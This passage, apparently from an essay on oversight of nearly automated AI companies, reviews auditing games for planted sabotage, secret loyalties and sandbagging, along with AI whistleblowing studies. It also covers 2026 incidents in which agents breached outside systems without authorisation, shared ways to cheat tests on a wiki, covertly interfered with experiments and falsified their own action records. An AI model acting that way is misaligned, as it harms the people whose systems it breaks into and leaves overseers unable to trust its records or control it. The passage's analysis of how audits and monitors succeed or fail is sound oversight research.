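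*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 52 programmers who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant that could write a complete, correct solution, while the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

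According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. If the assistant made no difference to learning, a gap this large would occur only about one time in a hundred. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. People without AI probably did better on these questions because they ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one for the AI group) and had to work out what had gone wrong.

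Scores varied a lot with how people used the assistant:

| How participants used the AI | Number of people | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
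| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The two people in the last row also delegated the coding, but they spent a few more minutes asking about the code and scored more than twice as high as those who just accepted it. This suggests that staff could let AI do the work and still understand it. But these groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the people who asked questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with. A company in a race would also be tempted to skip the questions to save time.

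The experiment lasted about an hour and tested whether people learn a new skill, so it doesn't show whether experts lose skills they already have. A researcher with fifteen years of debugging experience would presumably keep much of her ability for some time, though she would still need to learn new methods as the field changed. The participants had no reason to care about Trio after the experiment, and the assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which is far weaker than today's agents. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use agents, which need less human participation.

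In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by switching to a recruitment platform where they could record participants' screens. A government that required unaided human review at AI companies might need similar monitoring.

Evidence over longer periods is thinner. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a ten-week experiment by Jošt and colleagues with 32 undergraduates learning React, a tool for building websites. Students who relied more on AI acquired less skill, although weaker students may have relied on it more because they needed more help. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 37% described using AI to do work they could not do before. Some also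 said they had learned new skills. Developers can judge well what they now produce with AI, but they may misjudge what they could still do without it, because research from 2024 cited in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* suggests that people may not notice their skills decaying.

Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. If that holds for AI researchers, the prospect of an outside audit could keep some of them reading the AI agents' work, including work that auditors don't select.

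### Finding what someone has hidden in a model

In an auditing game, one team hides a flaw in a model and another looks for it. In the best-known game, which Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the model had a hidden aim of exploiting the system that scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams discovered this aim.

AI auditors can play the same game afresh as often as researchers like, whereas people know the answer after playing once, and there are few experts to recruit. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI auditor given the 2025 game found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many auditors raised this to 42%. If attempts failed independently and the system always recognised a correct answer, five attempts would be enough to reach 50%. The auditors tended to fixate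 on their early guesses, so they probably often missed the answer for the same reasons. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the auditors, so these results may overstate their ability.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test from 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flattered users, and others subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is now out of date. When it could only chat with a model, it identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. Its best tool, which used a second AI system to try many prompts, raised that to 58%. But the auditor could make ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success. A regulator would have to investigate all ten, and even with the best tool, all ten would be wrong in 42% of cases.

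The auditor's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Across all tools, it found an average of 51% of the hidden behaviours in the easiest group of models and 22% in the hardest. An outside auditor usually won't know how hard a model is to audit, so finding nothing is weak evidence that the model has no hidden behaviours unless she has tested her methods on models at least as hard.

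People can still add a lot to what AI auditors find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher working with an AI auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32, or one time in ten if the guesser knew that there were three saboteurs. The AI auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts that the auditor had rated most worrying.

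That result makes it more plausible that Anthropic's staff could find problems by reading only fifty of 100,000 flagged transcripts, as they reportedly did, provided they picked the fifty well. The test was easy, however, because the saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing and also misbehaved in some work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. In one respect it was harder than a real audit, because the two harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models. Scores alone would have been enough to distinguish all three saboteurs from a released model.

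### What access the auditors needed

Talking to a model is the easiest kind of access for a developer to grant, and sometimes it is enough. But members of the public don't have tools for searching the model's training data or reading its internal activity, both of which Anthropic found were key to winning the 2025 game.

Access to training data seems especially important for detecting secret loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained open models to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances and to behave normally otherwise. Auditors who could only converse with the models missed the loyalty when they didn't know whom it served, and usually missed it even when they did. An AI monitor that read a sample of the training examples flagged some of the planted ones, and a single suspicious example would be enough to start an investigation.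 Lamerton and Roger used fairly small models and few audits, and they warn that checking the data may not work against a more sophisticated attacker. Still, their experiment is the closest anyone has come to testing the case of the chief executive who wants the next model to favour him. It suggests that outsiders should ask for the training data before asking for more time with the finished model.

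The evidence on reading a model's internal activity is less clear. In AuditBench, tools that do this helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting method, and one made the auditor much less successful than chatting alone. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for medical models with planted biases. Access to internals helped an AI auditor find racial bias, but one such tool made it worse at finding age bias. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the auditor never tried one useful tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. More capable auditors may make better use of such tools.

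Auditors may need permission to change a model to detect some problems. *Sandbagging* means deliberately doing badly on a test, which could make a dangerous model look safe. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game between two teams at UK AISI. To win, the auditing team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for every model that was sandbagging and at 50% or less for every model that wasn't. According to co-author Sid Black's summary, neither prompting the models nor simple methods of examining their internals could consistently distinguish sandbagging from genuine poor performance. Further training restored the sandbagging models' full abilities, but it also improved the other models, which could make them look like sandbaggers. A developer that lets outsiders test a model may well refuse to let them retrain it.

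Auditors also rely on what models' written output reveals. In the experiment with medical models, the auditor succeeded much more often when a model's output tended to mention its bias. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported for AISI in December that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

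The experiments support a limited conclusion, that auditors sometimes find deliberately hidden behaviour and that the kind of access they get can decide whether they do. The success rates can't be used to predict how an audit of a frontier developer would go. In most of the experiments, both the auditors and the targets were weaker than today's models, and both will keep improving. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than ones that develop gradually over a long training run.

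### AI workers as whistleblowers

If AI replaces most of a developer's staff, it will see most of the evidence that employees see today. *AIs as Whistleblowers* points out that AI research agents can read a company's files and internal messages, while AI monitors can read the logs of people and other AI systems. It argues that developers could probably train these systems to investigate possible misconduct and report it when appropriate. This would answer a large part of the pessimists' case, since a leader could not count on an AI workforce to keep quiet.

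Today's models sometimes do such things without being asked. *Investigating Alignment Conflicts in Tool-Calling Enabled LLMs* gave open models confidential documents in 128 invented scenarios from 16 fields. The documents could bring a model's concern for the public into conflict with its instructions, such as an instruction to record problems only internally. Models overrode their instructions up to 47.7% of the time, by whistleblowing, leaking data or tampering with evidence. An overseer would welcome some of these acts and be alarmed by others, and because the figure combines them, it doesn't show how often the models reported wrongdoing properly.

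The same model may also react differently from one run to the next. *Why did my model do that?* describes a test in which a model had to improve an email to investors for a company based in Myanmar. While reading the company's files, the model discovered that the main client was using the product for mass surveillance. Sometimes the model added its concerns to the email, sometimes it refused to finish the task, and sometimes it just improved the email as instructed.

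Inconsistency of this kind could help outsiders. If each agent that saw the evidence had an independent 10% chance of reporting it, fifty agents would produce at least one report 99.5% of the time. Human insiders may wait for one another to report or worry about their careers, but AI agents have no company shares to lose. But the developer can change all of its agents at once. If new training or instructions cut each agent's chance of reporting to zero, adding thousands more agents would still produce no reports.

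Instructions appear to affect whether AI agents report wrongdoing. Dubach's *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* quotes Anthropic's warning that whistleblowing by its Opus models could misfire if users gave them incomplete or misleading information along with certain kinds of prompt. An executive who can encourage reporting through his instructions can presumably discourage it the same way. He can also control which files the agents see.

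The direct evidence on training is weaker, but Sheshadri and colleagues offer a worrying parallel. Before their audits, they trained models not to confess their hidden behaviours, and the models then confessed far less often. A developer with much greater resources could probably also train its agents not to report their superiors. It might do so without a sinister motive, since people currently regard unprompted reporting as a fault, as *AIs as Whistleblowers* notes. Customers have good reason not to want an assistant that might send their private documents to the police.

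False reports are a serious objection to AI whistleblowing, and these experiments give no reliable rate for them. The rate matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, ten of which involve real misconduct, and the agents report half of those ten. If they also wrongly report one innocent task in a thousand, a regulator receives five true reports and about a hundred false ones every day, and would soon stop reading them. If they wrongly report only one in 100,000, the regulator receives about one false report a day along with the five true ones, and the system would be extremely valuable.

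An AI that reports a danger to the person in charge is easier to accept than one that reports on that person. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026) cites a study in which one of Anthropic's Sonnet models warned its user after detecting an attempt to hijack it, though this sometimes interfered with its task. Such warnings improve internal oversight, but they don't help society if the user is the problem.

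People may also make more improper requests of AI than of human staff. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people were more likely to ask AI agents than human agents for profitable misconduct, and the AI agents were more likely to comply. Their own experiment tested whether third-party observers could contain the harm to a charity, and they concluded that whistleblowers could. A nearly automated company would have few human observers left to report misconduct.

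An AI agent that does object may not do so openly. Anthropic has found cases in which models disapproved of an experiment at an AI lab and interfered with it, some secretly and others openly. Secret interference is worse for outsiders than obedience because it corrupts the records an auditor would later rely on. An agent that refused and explained why would at least leave evidence of a disagreement.

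### Who receives the findings

In the experiment with the three saboteurs, the human auditor was Sam Bowman, who plays a similar part in Anthropic's real audits. He wrote that he would "try hard to block broad deployment" of the saboteurs, which would have meant arguing with his own employer. The public knows about the test because Anthropic chose to publish it. If the company had found a real saboteur with the same methods, its leaders would have learned a great deal, but people outside would have found out only if the company or one of its staff disclosed it.

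An outside auditor using the same AI system could send such findings straight to a regulator, but only if she had enough access to produce them. Bodkin and colleagues describe a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators' independence, transparency and access to systems, data and documents. It doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who did the work. A 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues goes further. From the second of its four assurance levels up, auditors would have deep access for months and could interview staff.

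An AI auditor's technical skill can't make up for a lack of independence. If a company's own auditor found that a model was secretly loyal to the chief executive, its report would go to people who work for him, and outsiders might learn no more than if the auditor had missed it.

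## How outsiders have learned what happens inside AI companies

The experiments on AI auditors do not show who would tell the public about a real problem. In practice, employees have talked to reporters, victims have published what happened to them, outside researchers have followed traces on the internet, and companies have searched their own logs and released some of the results. These routes differ in who decides what to disclose, and near-automation would affect some of them much more than others.

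### Employees who talked

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, then a reporter at Vox, revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention the agreement. It stayed secret for at least a year, even though departing employees had seen it. Jacob Hilton, a former researcher, had signed about a year before the article to protect his shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former researcher, had refused, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Within days of the article, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares and released most former staff from the promise.

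OpenAI could have disclosed the terms at any time, while former staff could do so only by making a great personal sacrifice. Far fewer people would leave a nearly automated company, and it could afford to offer each of them much more to keep quiet.

A month later, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. Eleven of the signers had worked or still worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind (Robins-Early, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*). They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account while governments did not. The letter revealed no particular incident, so readers had to trust the signers' judgement. By contrast, anyone could read the exit agreements, which may be why OpenAI gave way so quickly.

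### Protests and petitions

Staff can also put pressure on a company over work that outsiders know little about. Google began working on Project Maven, a defence contract, in September 2017. The press learned of it in March 2018, after employees had begun to argue about it on an internal mailing list. About 4,000 employees signed a protest letter, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. The protest worked because Google needed those people, and a company that needed only forty employees could have ignored it.

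TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a 2026 letter whose signers accused US officials of pressing AI companies to drop their limits on military use. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept terms that Anthropic had rejected, and the signers thought officials were playing the companies off against each other. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote. The public already knew about the dispute, so the letter served mainly to let employees at rival companies know that they would not be alone if they objected.

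The July 2026 statement on pacing automated AI research had far more signatures, but it was hardly a protest, since both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), which also reported the endorsements. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, counts 1,224 signers, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Even so, some staff preferred not to be identified. Almost a quarter of the 1,134 signers were anonymous in an early copy of the list, saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*.

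The statement warned that the companies could be close to automating AI research. Their leaders had already said so in public, and the signatures showed that many of their staff agreed. Once the companies had nearly automated this work, most of the people left to sign such a statement would be executives.

### When staff restored a chief executive

Staff have also used their power against the people who were supposed to oversee the company. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Within five days he had returned, and most of the directors who had removed him had left the board.

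The employees had several reasons to support Altman. The board had hardly explained its decision, and the crisis put a planned sale of employees' shares in doubt. The directors could have published their reasons, but outsiders waited about six months for a detailed account. In May 2024 Helen Toner, a former director, said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from it. By then a law firm working for the new board had concluded that his conduct did not require his removal.

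Staff overturned a board decision in less than a week with 700 signatures and a threat to resign, so pessimists about automation are right that a company depends on its staff. But pessimists tend to assume that staff will use this power to restrain leaders, and here staff used it to protect Altman. In a nearly automated company, the threat would have had little effect, and the outcome would have depended on whether the board or Altman controlled the AI agents.

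### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face knew that AI agents had broken into its systems before OpenAI knew that the agents were its own. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July 2026 but could not say whose model was behind it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal security alert led OpenAI staff to the agents' activity on 19 July, they connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company told the public on 21 July.

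Two people gave Reuters a somewhat different account, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. They said OpenAI worked out its role only after Hugging Face's post of 16 July. By the time OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. The accounts disagree about what alerted OpenAI and when, but in both, Hugging Face went public first.

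In late May, eight weeks before the public announcement, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June and that the on-call staff decided the test could continue. The message board helped cause an outage in early July, but the leaders handling the outage did not know what the internal team had seen.

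The people who saw the early signs did not understand them, so having human insiders did not guarantee a warning. Automated monitoring might have done better. OpenAI had not run its monitors of agents' written reasoning on these tests, but it estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is for the monitoring system in use by late August, when investigators already knew what to look for. An earlier alert would also have gone to OpenAI's staff, who might have stopped the attack without telling anyone outside the company.

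Even if OpenAI had been almost fully automated, Hugging Face could still have discovered and reported the break-in. But this kind of reporting only works when someone outside the company is harmed and notices it. A ministry using a model with a secret loyalty might never notice anything wrong.

### Outside investigators on the company's terms

OpenAI then allowed three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. The visit was meant to last two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice, for six days in total. The company paid no fee but gave the team about $400,000 of computing credits. It also decided which questions and dates the team would cover, and it excluded the incidents during training, the later compromise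 of its own systems and its handling of the affair. The investigators could therefore say little about what OpenAI's staff had known, though they could say a lot about what the agents had done.

OpenAI gave the three-person team more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. This was too much to read in the time available, so the team delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The investigation depended on these records, but some of them were wrong. In about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, an agent had successfully falsified parts of the record of its own actions, though only on a small scale.

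METR's private report, which OpenAI saw, contained more than a hundred excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the published version. OpenAI could also remove any other non-public information, although METR says the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. METR also admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. This worry affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its findings.

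Still, OpenAI shared a great deal within days of a serious embarrassment, and METR considers that a good precedent. More automation would leave future investigators with more records to study and make them even more dependent on AI to read those records, but it would not give them any right of access to the companies.

Outside testers who run a model themselves depend less on the company's cooperation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that on 4 August AISI reported an incident from its own testing, in which Claude Mythos 5 had acted without authorisation on the live internet. AISI still needed access to the model, but it could learn about the incident without help from Anthropic's staff.

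### Public traces and private knowledge

OpenAI's agents had also spent about two months using a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board, where they shared ways to cheat on tests. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that independent researchers called the Nightingale collective found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The activity stopped abruptly after people or organisations linked to OpenAI visited the site, which suggested that someone at the company had found out.

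Outsiders could not tell from the edits who knew about the wiki, but unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressed employees to keep quiet, and it confirmed the incident only after Reuters published its story in September. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether there were similar cases, and one of them said the company had refused to answer.

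This case is a better argument for human insiders than most of the open letters are. Outsiders learned from a public website what the agents had done, but only from employees that the company had known and stayed silent. If OpenAI had been nearly automated, the edits would still have been visible, but the evidence about who knew might have existed only in OpenAI's own logs, controlled by the executives it would embarrass.

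### What companies found in their own records

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to search its records for similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, found three in which a model had reached the internet and gained access to real systems, and disclosed them on 30 July. Stan reports that in August Anthropic found a fourth, which had happened in January. The public learned of it in September, about eight months after it happened.

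Anthropic says its much larger scan of about 481 million transcripts re-identified these four incidents and found no others as severe. Press coverage has instead credited that scan with discovering them. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those.

The scan found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it works. A scan with an independent 50% chance of missing each incident would find all four only 6% of the time. But the same outside partner had built the tests that produced all four, and Anthropic already knew what the incidents looked like.

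Sometimes the logs that reviewers would search were never made. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled safety filters on Anthropic's human feedback platforms until April 2026. The setting also turned off the logging of flagged traffic, so later reviewers would have had to search the raw transcripts for it.

A better search for incidents could remove only part of the delay before outsiders learn of them, as the breach of an Australian government website shows. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach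 by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. The agency noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

The agency therefore waited 83 days for the email. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to identify the breach, then said nothing for at least 29 more. Faster automated searches could shorten the first period, but shortening the second would require a decision by the company or a rule that binds it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and now thought it better to share partial information. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials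 as furious.

OpenAI's search uncovered the breach. Kwon agreed at the hearing that it "might not have been discovered" if the company had not emailed the agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. This is the best real-world evidence so far that automation could improve oversight, because no human staff could have searched the records at that scale. But the review was using about 7,000 specialised chips and costing more than $500,000 a day, so few regulators could afford to repeat it even if OpenAI gave them all the data.

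### The cases compared

The table measures the wait from the event to the first disclosure outside the company, unless it says otherwise.

| Case | Channel | Outsiders' wait | Who could disclose | Likely effect of near-automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Project Maven contract | Staff | About six months | Google, the government, staff | Fewer leaks and much weaker protests |
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Former staff | At least a year | OpenAI, or former staff at great cost | Channel mostly gone |
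| Reasons for Altman's dismissal | Former director | About six months | The directors | Directors could still talk, but staff could not force a reversal |
| Open letters of 2024 and 2026 | Staff, sometimes with management | No specific secret | The signers | Fewer signers with less influence |
| German wiki | Outside researchers and staff | Weeks after staff knew | OpenAI, staff, anyone who studied the site | Edits still visible, but fewer people to say who knew |
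| Hugging Face intrusion | Victim, then OpenAI | Five days for the attack, ten for its source | Hugging Face, OpenAI | Victim could still report, and OpenAI might notice sooner |
| Anthropic's four test incidents | Company's search of its records | Up to eight months | Mainly Anthropic | Faster search, but the company still decides |
| Medicare portal | Company's search of its records | 83 days until the agency got an email | OpenAI | Faster search, but the company still decides |

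### Cases that nobody outside has found

The table can't show how often AI companies hide problems or which channel uncovers most of them, because it contains only cases that became public. Break-ins are easier to discover than most misconduct, since they leave traces on other people's computers. If a research director quietly drops a safety test, no victim could discover it by checking a server log. OpenAI appears more often than its rivals, which could be because it had more incidents, searched harder for them or employed more people willing to talk. A company may have no entry because it didn't look for incidents.

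The average wait among known incidents is also shorter than the average among all incidents. Suppose a company had ten incidents in June 2026, five of which surface within three months and five only after three years. By December outsiders would know only of the first five, and would conclude that such secrets come out quickly.

Several of the 2026 cases also came to light through a single discovery. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it, and OpenAI then admitted its part. That admission led Anthropic to search its own tests. OpenAI says in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it also learned of the Australian incidents after the Hugging Face affair. If Hugging Face had kept poorer logs or said nothing, outsiders might have learned about the other incidents much later or not at all.

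## Workers in other industries: their numbers after automation and their part in exposing wrongdoing

Most known cases at AI companies are only a few years old, and none of those companies has yet lost most of its staff. Older industries have a longer record. Economists have followed employment in some of them through two centuries of automation, and fraud researchers have identified who uncovered wrongdoing in more than two thousand cases.

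### Textiles, steel and cars

In 1958 American mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers, and the steel industry employed over 500,000. By 2011 the mills had 16,000 and the steelmakers 100,000. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen 2019) attributes most of this decline to technology and changing demand, and only part to trade. It also shows that employment in textiles, steel and car manufacturing had grown for decades before it fell, even though productivity was rising quickly then too. During the nineteenth century a cotton worker's hourly output rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, which would have more than tripled the labour needed.

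Bessen explains the rise and the fall with one small model. Suppose each worker produces A units of cloth, so that L workers produce A × L. If mills compete with one another, the price p falls to the labour cost of a unit, which is w/A when the wage is w. Customers buy D(p) units at that price, so the number of workers is:

L = D(p)/A

Higher productivity therefore has two opposite effects. It lowers the price, which increases the amount people buy, but it also reduces the labour in each unit. The balance depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. If e is constant and wages don't change, purchases grow in proportion to A^e. Dividing by A gives the result for employment:

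L is proportional to A^(e − 1)

When A doubles, employment rises by 41% if e is 1.5, stays the same if e is 1, and falls by 29% if e is 0.5.

In practice e changes as a product gets cheaper. Bessen borrows an idea that Jules Dupuit published in 1844, that people have many uses for a good and value some of them much more than others. When cloth is expensive, people buy it for their first set of clothes and little else, so a lower price opens up many new uses, such as curtains. Once cloth is cheap, they already have nearly all they want. In the simplest version, where the uses range evenly from worthless up to some highest value, employment peaks when the price has fallen to half of that highest value. Bessen's estimates of e fell from well above 1 to almost zero in all three industries:

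| Product | Innovation that began the rapid growth | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | Power loom (1814) | 2.13 in 1810 | 0.02 in 1995 |
| Steel | Bessemer process (1856) | 3.49 in 1860 | 0.16 in 1982 |
| Cars | Assembly line (1913) | 6.77 in 1910 | 0.15 in 2007 |

He calls these estimates very rough. His demand curves account for at least 98% of the variation in the data, but a close fit is easy to get when both quantities follow a long trend.

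The model also covers only machines that make workers more productive. Bessen says that once machines replace people completely, demand for the product no longer creates jobs. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he found only one, elevator operator, that disappeared largely because of automation. This is somewhat reassuring for AI researchers while automation is partial, but near-complete automation would put most of them in nearly the same position as the elevator operators.

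### What plays the part of demand in AI research

A mill sells its cloth to the public, whereas an AI developer is the main customer for its own research, so demand here means how much more research its executives order when an advance becomes cheaper. Executives may take longer than cloth buyers to decide they have enough, because a developer wants its models to be better than its rivals', however good those already are. If labour were the only cost, this would be a good reason to expect hiring to rise for some time.

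But research also uses computing power, which doesn't get cheaper when researchers become more productive. Suppose salaries make up a share s of the cost of an advance and computing power the rest. A one per cent rise in A lowers the total cost by only s per cent, so employment changes by about e × s − 1 per cent. Employment grows only if e is greater than 1/s. If salaries are a fifth of the cost, e has to be above 5, which is higher than Bessen's early estimates for cloth and steel.

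Suppose, for illustration, that an advance costs $100 million, of which $20 million is salaries. If researchers become twice as productive, the cost falls to $90 million. If e is 1.5, the company orders 17% more research, but each advance needs half as much labour, so employment falls by 41%. If computing power cost nothing, the same elasticity would have raised employment by 41%. The condition also gets harder to meet each time productivity rises, because salaries become a smaller share of the cost.

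This still assumes that the company can buy as many chips as it wants. If it can't get any more, and each experiment needs a fixed amount of computing power, it can't do more research, so doubling each researcher's output would halve the number of researchers it needs. In reality the supply of chips is growing, and good researchers find ways to learn more from each experiment. At the growth rate of 3.3-fold a year that Lermen uses, a developer whose researchers became twice as productive in a year could employ 65% more of them. Staff numbers could therefore still rise early on despite a shortage of chips, but they would probably fall once productivity grew faster than the stock of chips, as most people expect it to when research is nearly automated.

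Employment could also rise and fall much faster than it did in textiles. In Bessen's model, employment depends on how far the price has fallen, however long that takes. The inflation-adjusted price of cotton cloth fell roughly a thousandfold in two centuries. If AI cut the labour cost of research by that much in ten years, hiring might peak and collapse within a few years. Bessen limited his forecasts to ten or twenty years, partly because markets might saturate and AI might replace whole occupations.

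The textile industry also started with far more workers than an AI developer has. Mills lost about 95% of their production workers between 1958 and 2011 and still had 16,000. A developer with 4,000 insiders that lost the same proportion would have 200, and the near-total automation that pessimists describe would leave fewer.

### Coal miners and oil workers

Employees can also influence a company by stopping work. The political theorist Timothy Mitchell (2009) argues in *Carbon democracy* that coal gave workers unusual power to do this and that the shift to oil removed much of it.

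By the late nineteenth century, industrial countries depended on coal from a few mining regions. Most of it passed through the same few junctions on its way by rail and canal to ports, factories and power stations, so miners, railwaymen and dockers could cut off the supply. Miners often worked underground in pairs, making their own decisions without a supervisor watching, and they went on strike to defend this independence as well as their pay. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners struck about three times as often as the average for workers in major industries. After a wave of German mining strikes in 1889, Kaiser Wilhelm II abandoned Bismarck's hard line and backed labour reforms. Mitchell thinks the threat of such stoppages helped push industrialists and their political allies to accept universal suffrage and the welfare state.

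Oil comes to the surface under its own pressure, so producing the same amount of energy takes fewer workers than with coal, and they work above ground, where managers can see them. Pipelines replaced railway crews, and oil-fired ships needed no stokers. If a strike closed one port, tankers could load at another. Mitchell quotes a Lebanese official who complained that a single cotton mill in Tripoli employed four times as many people as the city's oil terminal and refinery together. He adds that American planners moved western Europe from coal to oil after the Second World War partly to weaken its miners. If he is right, leaders sometimes choose a technology because it weakens workers, and not only because of its cost.

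Oil workers still went on strike. In 1948 Iraqi workers shut down K3, a pumping station where the pipeline from Kirkuk divided, and guarded it so that no fuel could leave. The stoppage lasted two weeks, until the company surrounded the station with machine guns and armoured cars and cut off the strikers' food. The strikers set out to march 250 kilometres to Baghdad, but the police trapped them at Fallujah.

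Mitchell's critics think he gives too much weight to pipes and railways. In *Book Review*, written for the geography journal Antipode, Labban (2013) accuses him of being selective about strikes. Mitchell's book omits, for example, the Mexican oil strikes of the 1930s, which ended with the government nationalising the industry. Labban also sees a contradiction between the claim that oil networks are hard to interrupt and the fact that companies and governments repeatedly interrupted them for their own purposes. He objects, too, that Mitchell leaves out the parties, newspapers and shared beliefs that allowed miners to act together. Some readers replied that Mitchell never denied the importance of people, and that no book can cover everything.

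The events at K3 support Labban on one point. A fairly small group of workers did stop the oil, and they lost because the company and the state used force. A small staff can therefore have a lot of power if nobody else can do their jobs and they are willing to act together. The last forty people at an AI developer might have this power for a while, if nobody else could direct its agents well. But their employer would be working hard to automate those tasks too, and it could probably replace a striker with AI more quickly than an oil company could train a new pump operator. The staff who forced Google to give up Project Maven and OpenAI to take back its chief executive were not competing with AI for their jobs.

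Technicians at data centres would be harder to replace, since somebody has to repair the machines. But a developer with several sites could move much of its computing work between them, as oil companies rerouted tankers. The technicians would also know little about what the machines were computing.

### Who uncovers fraud

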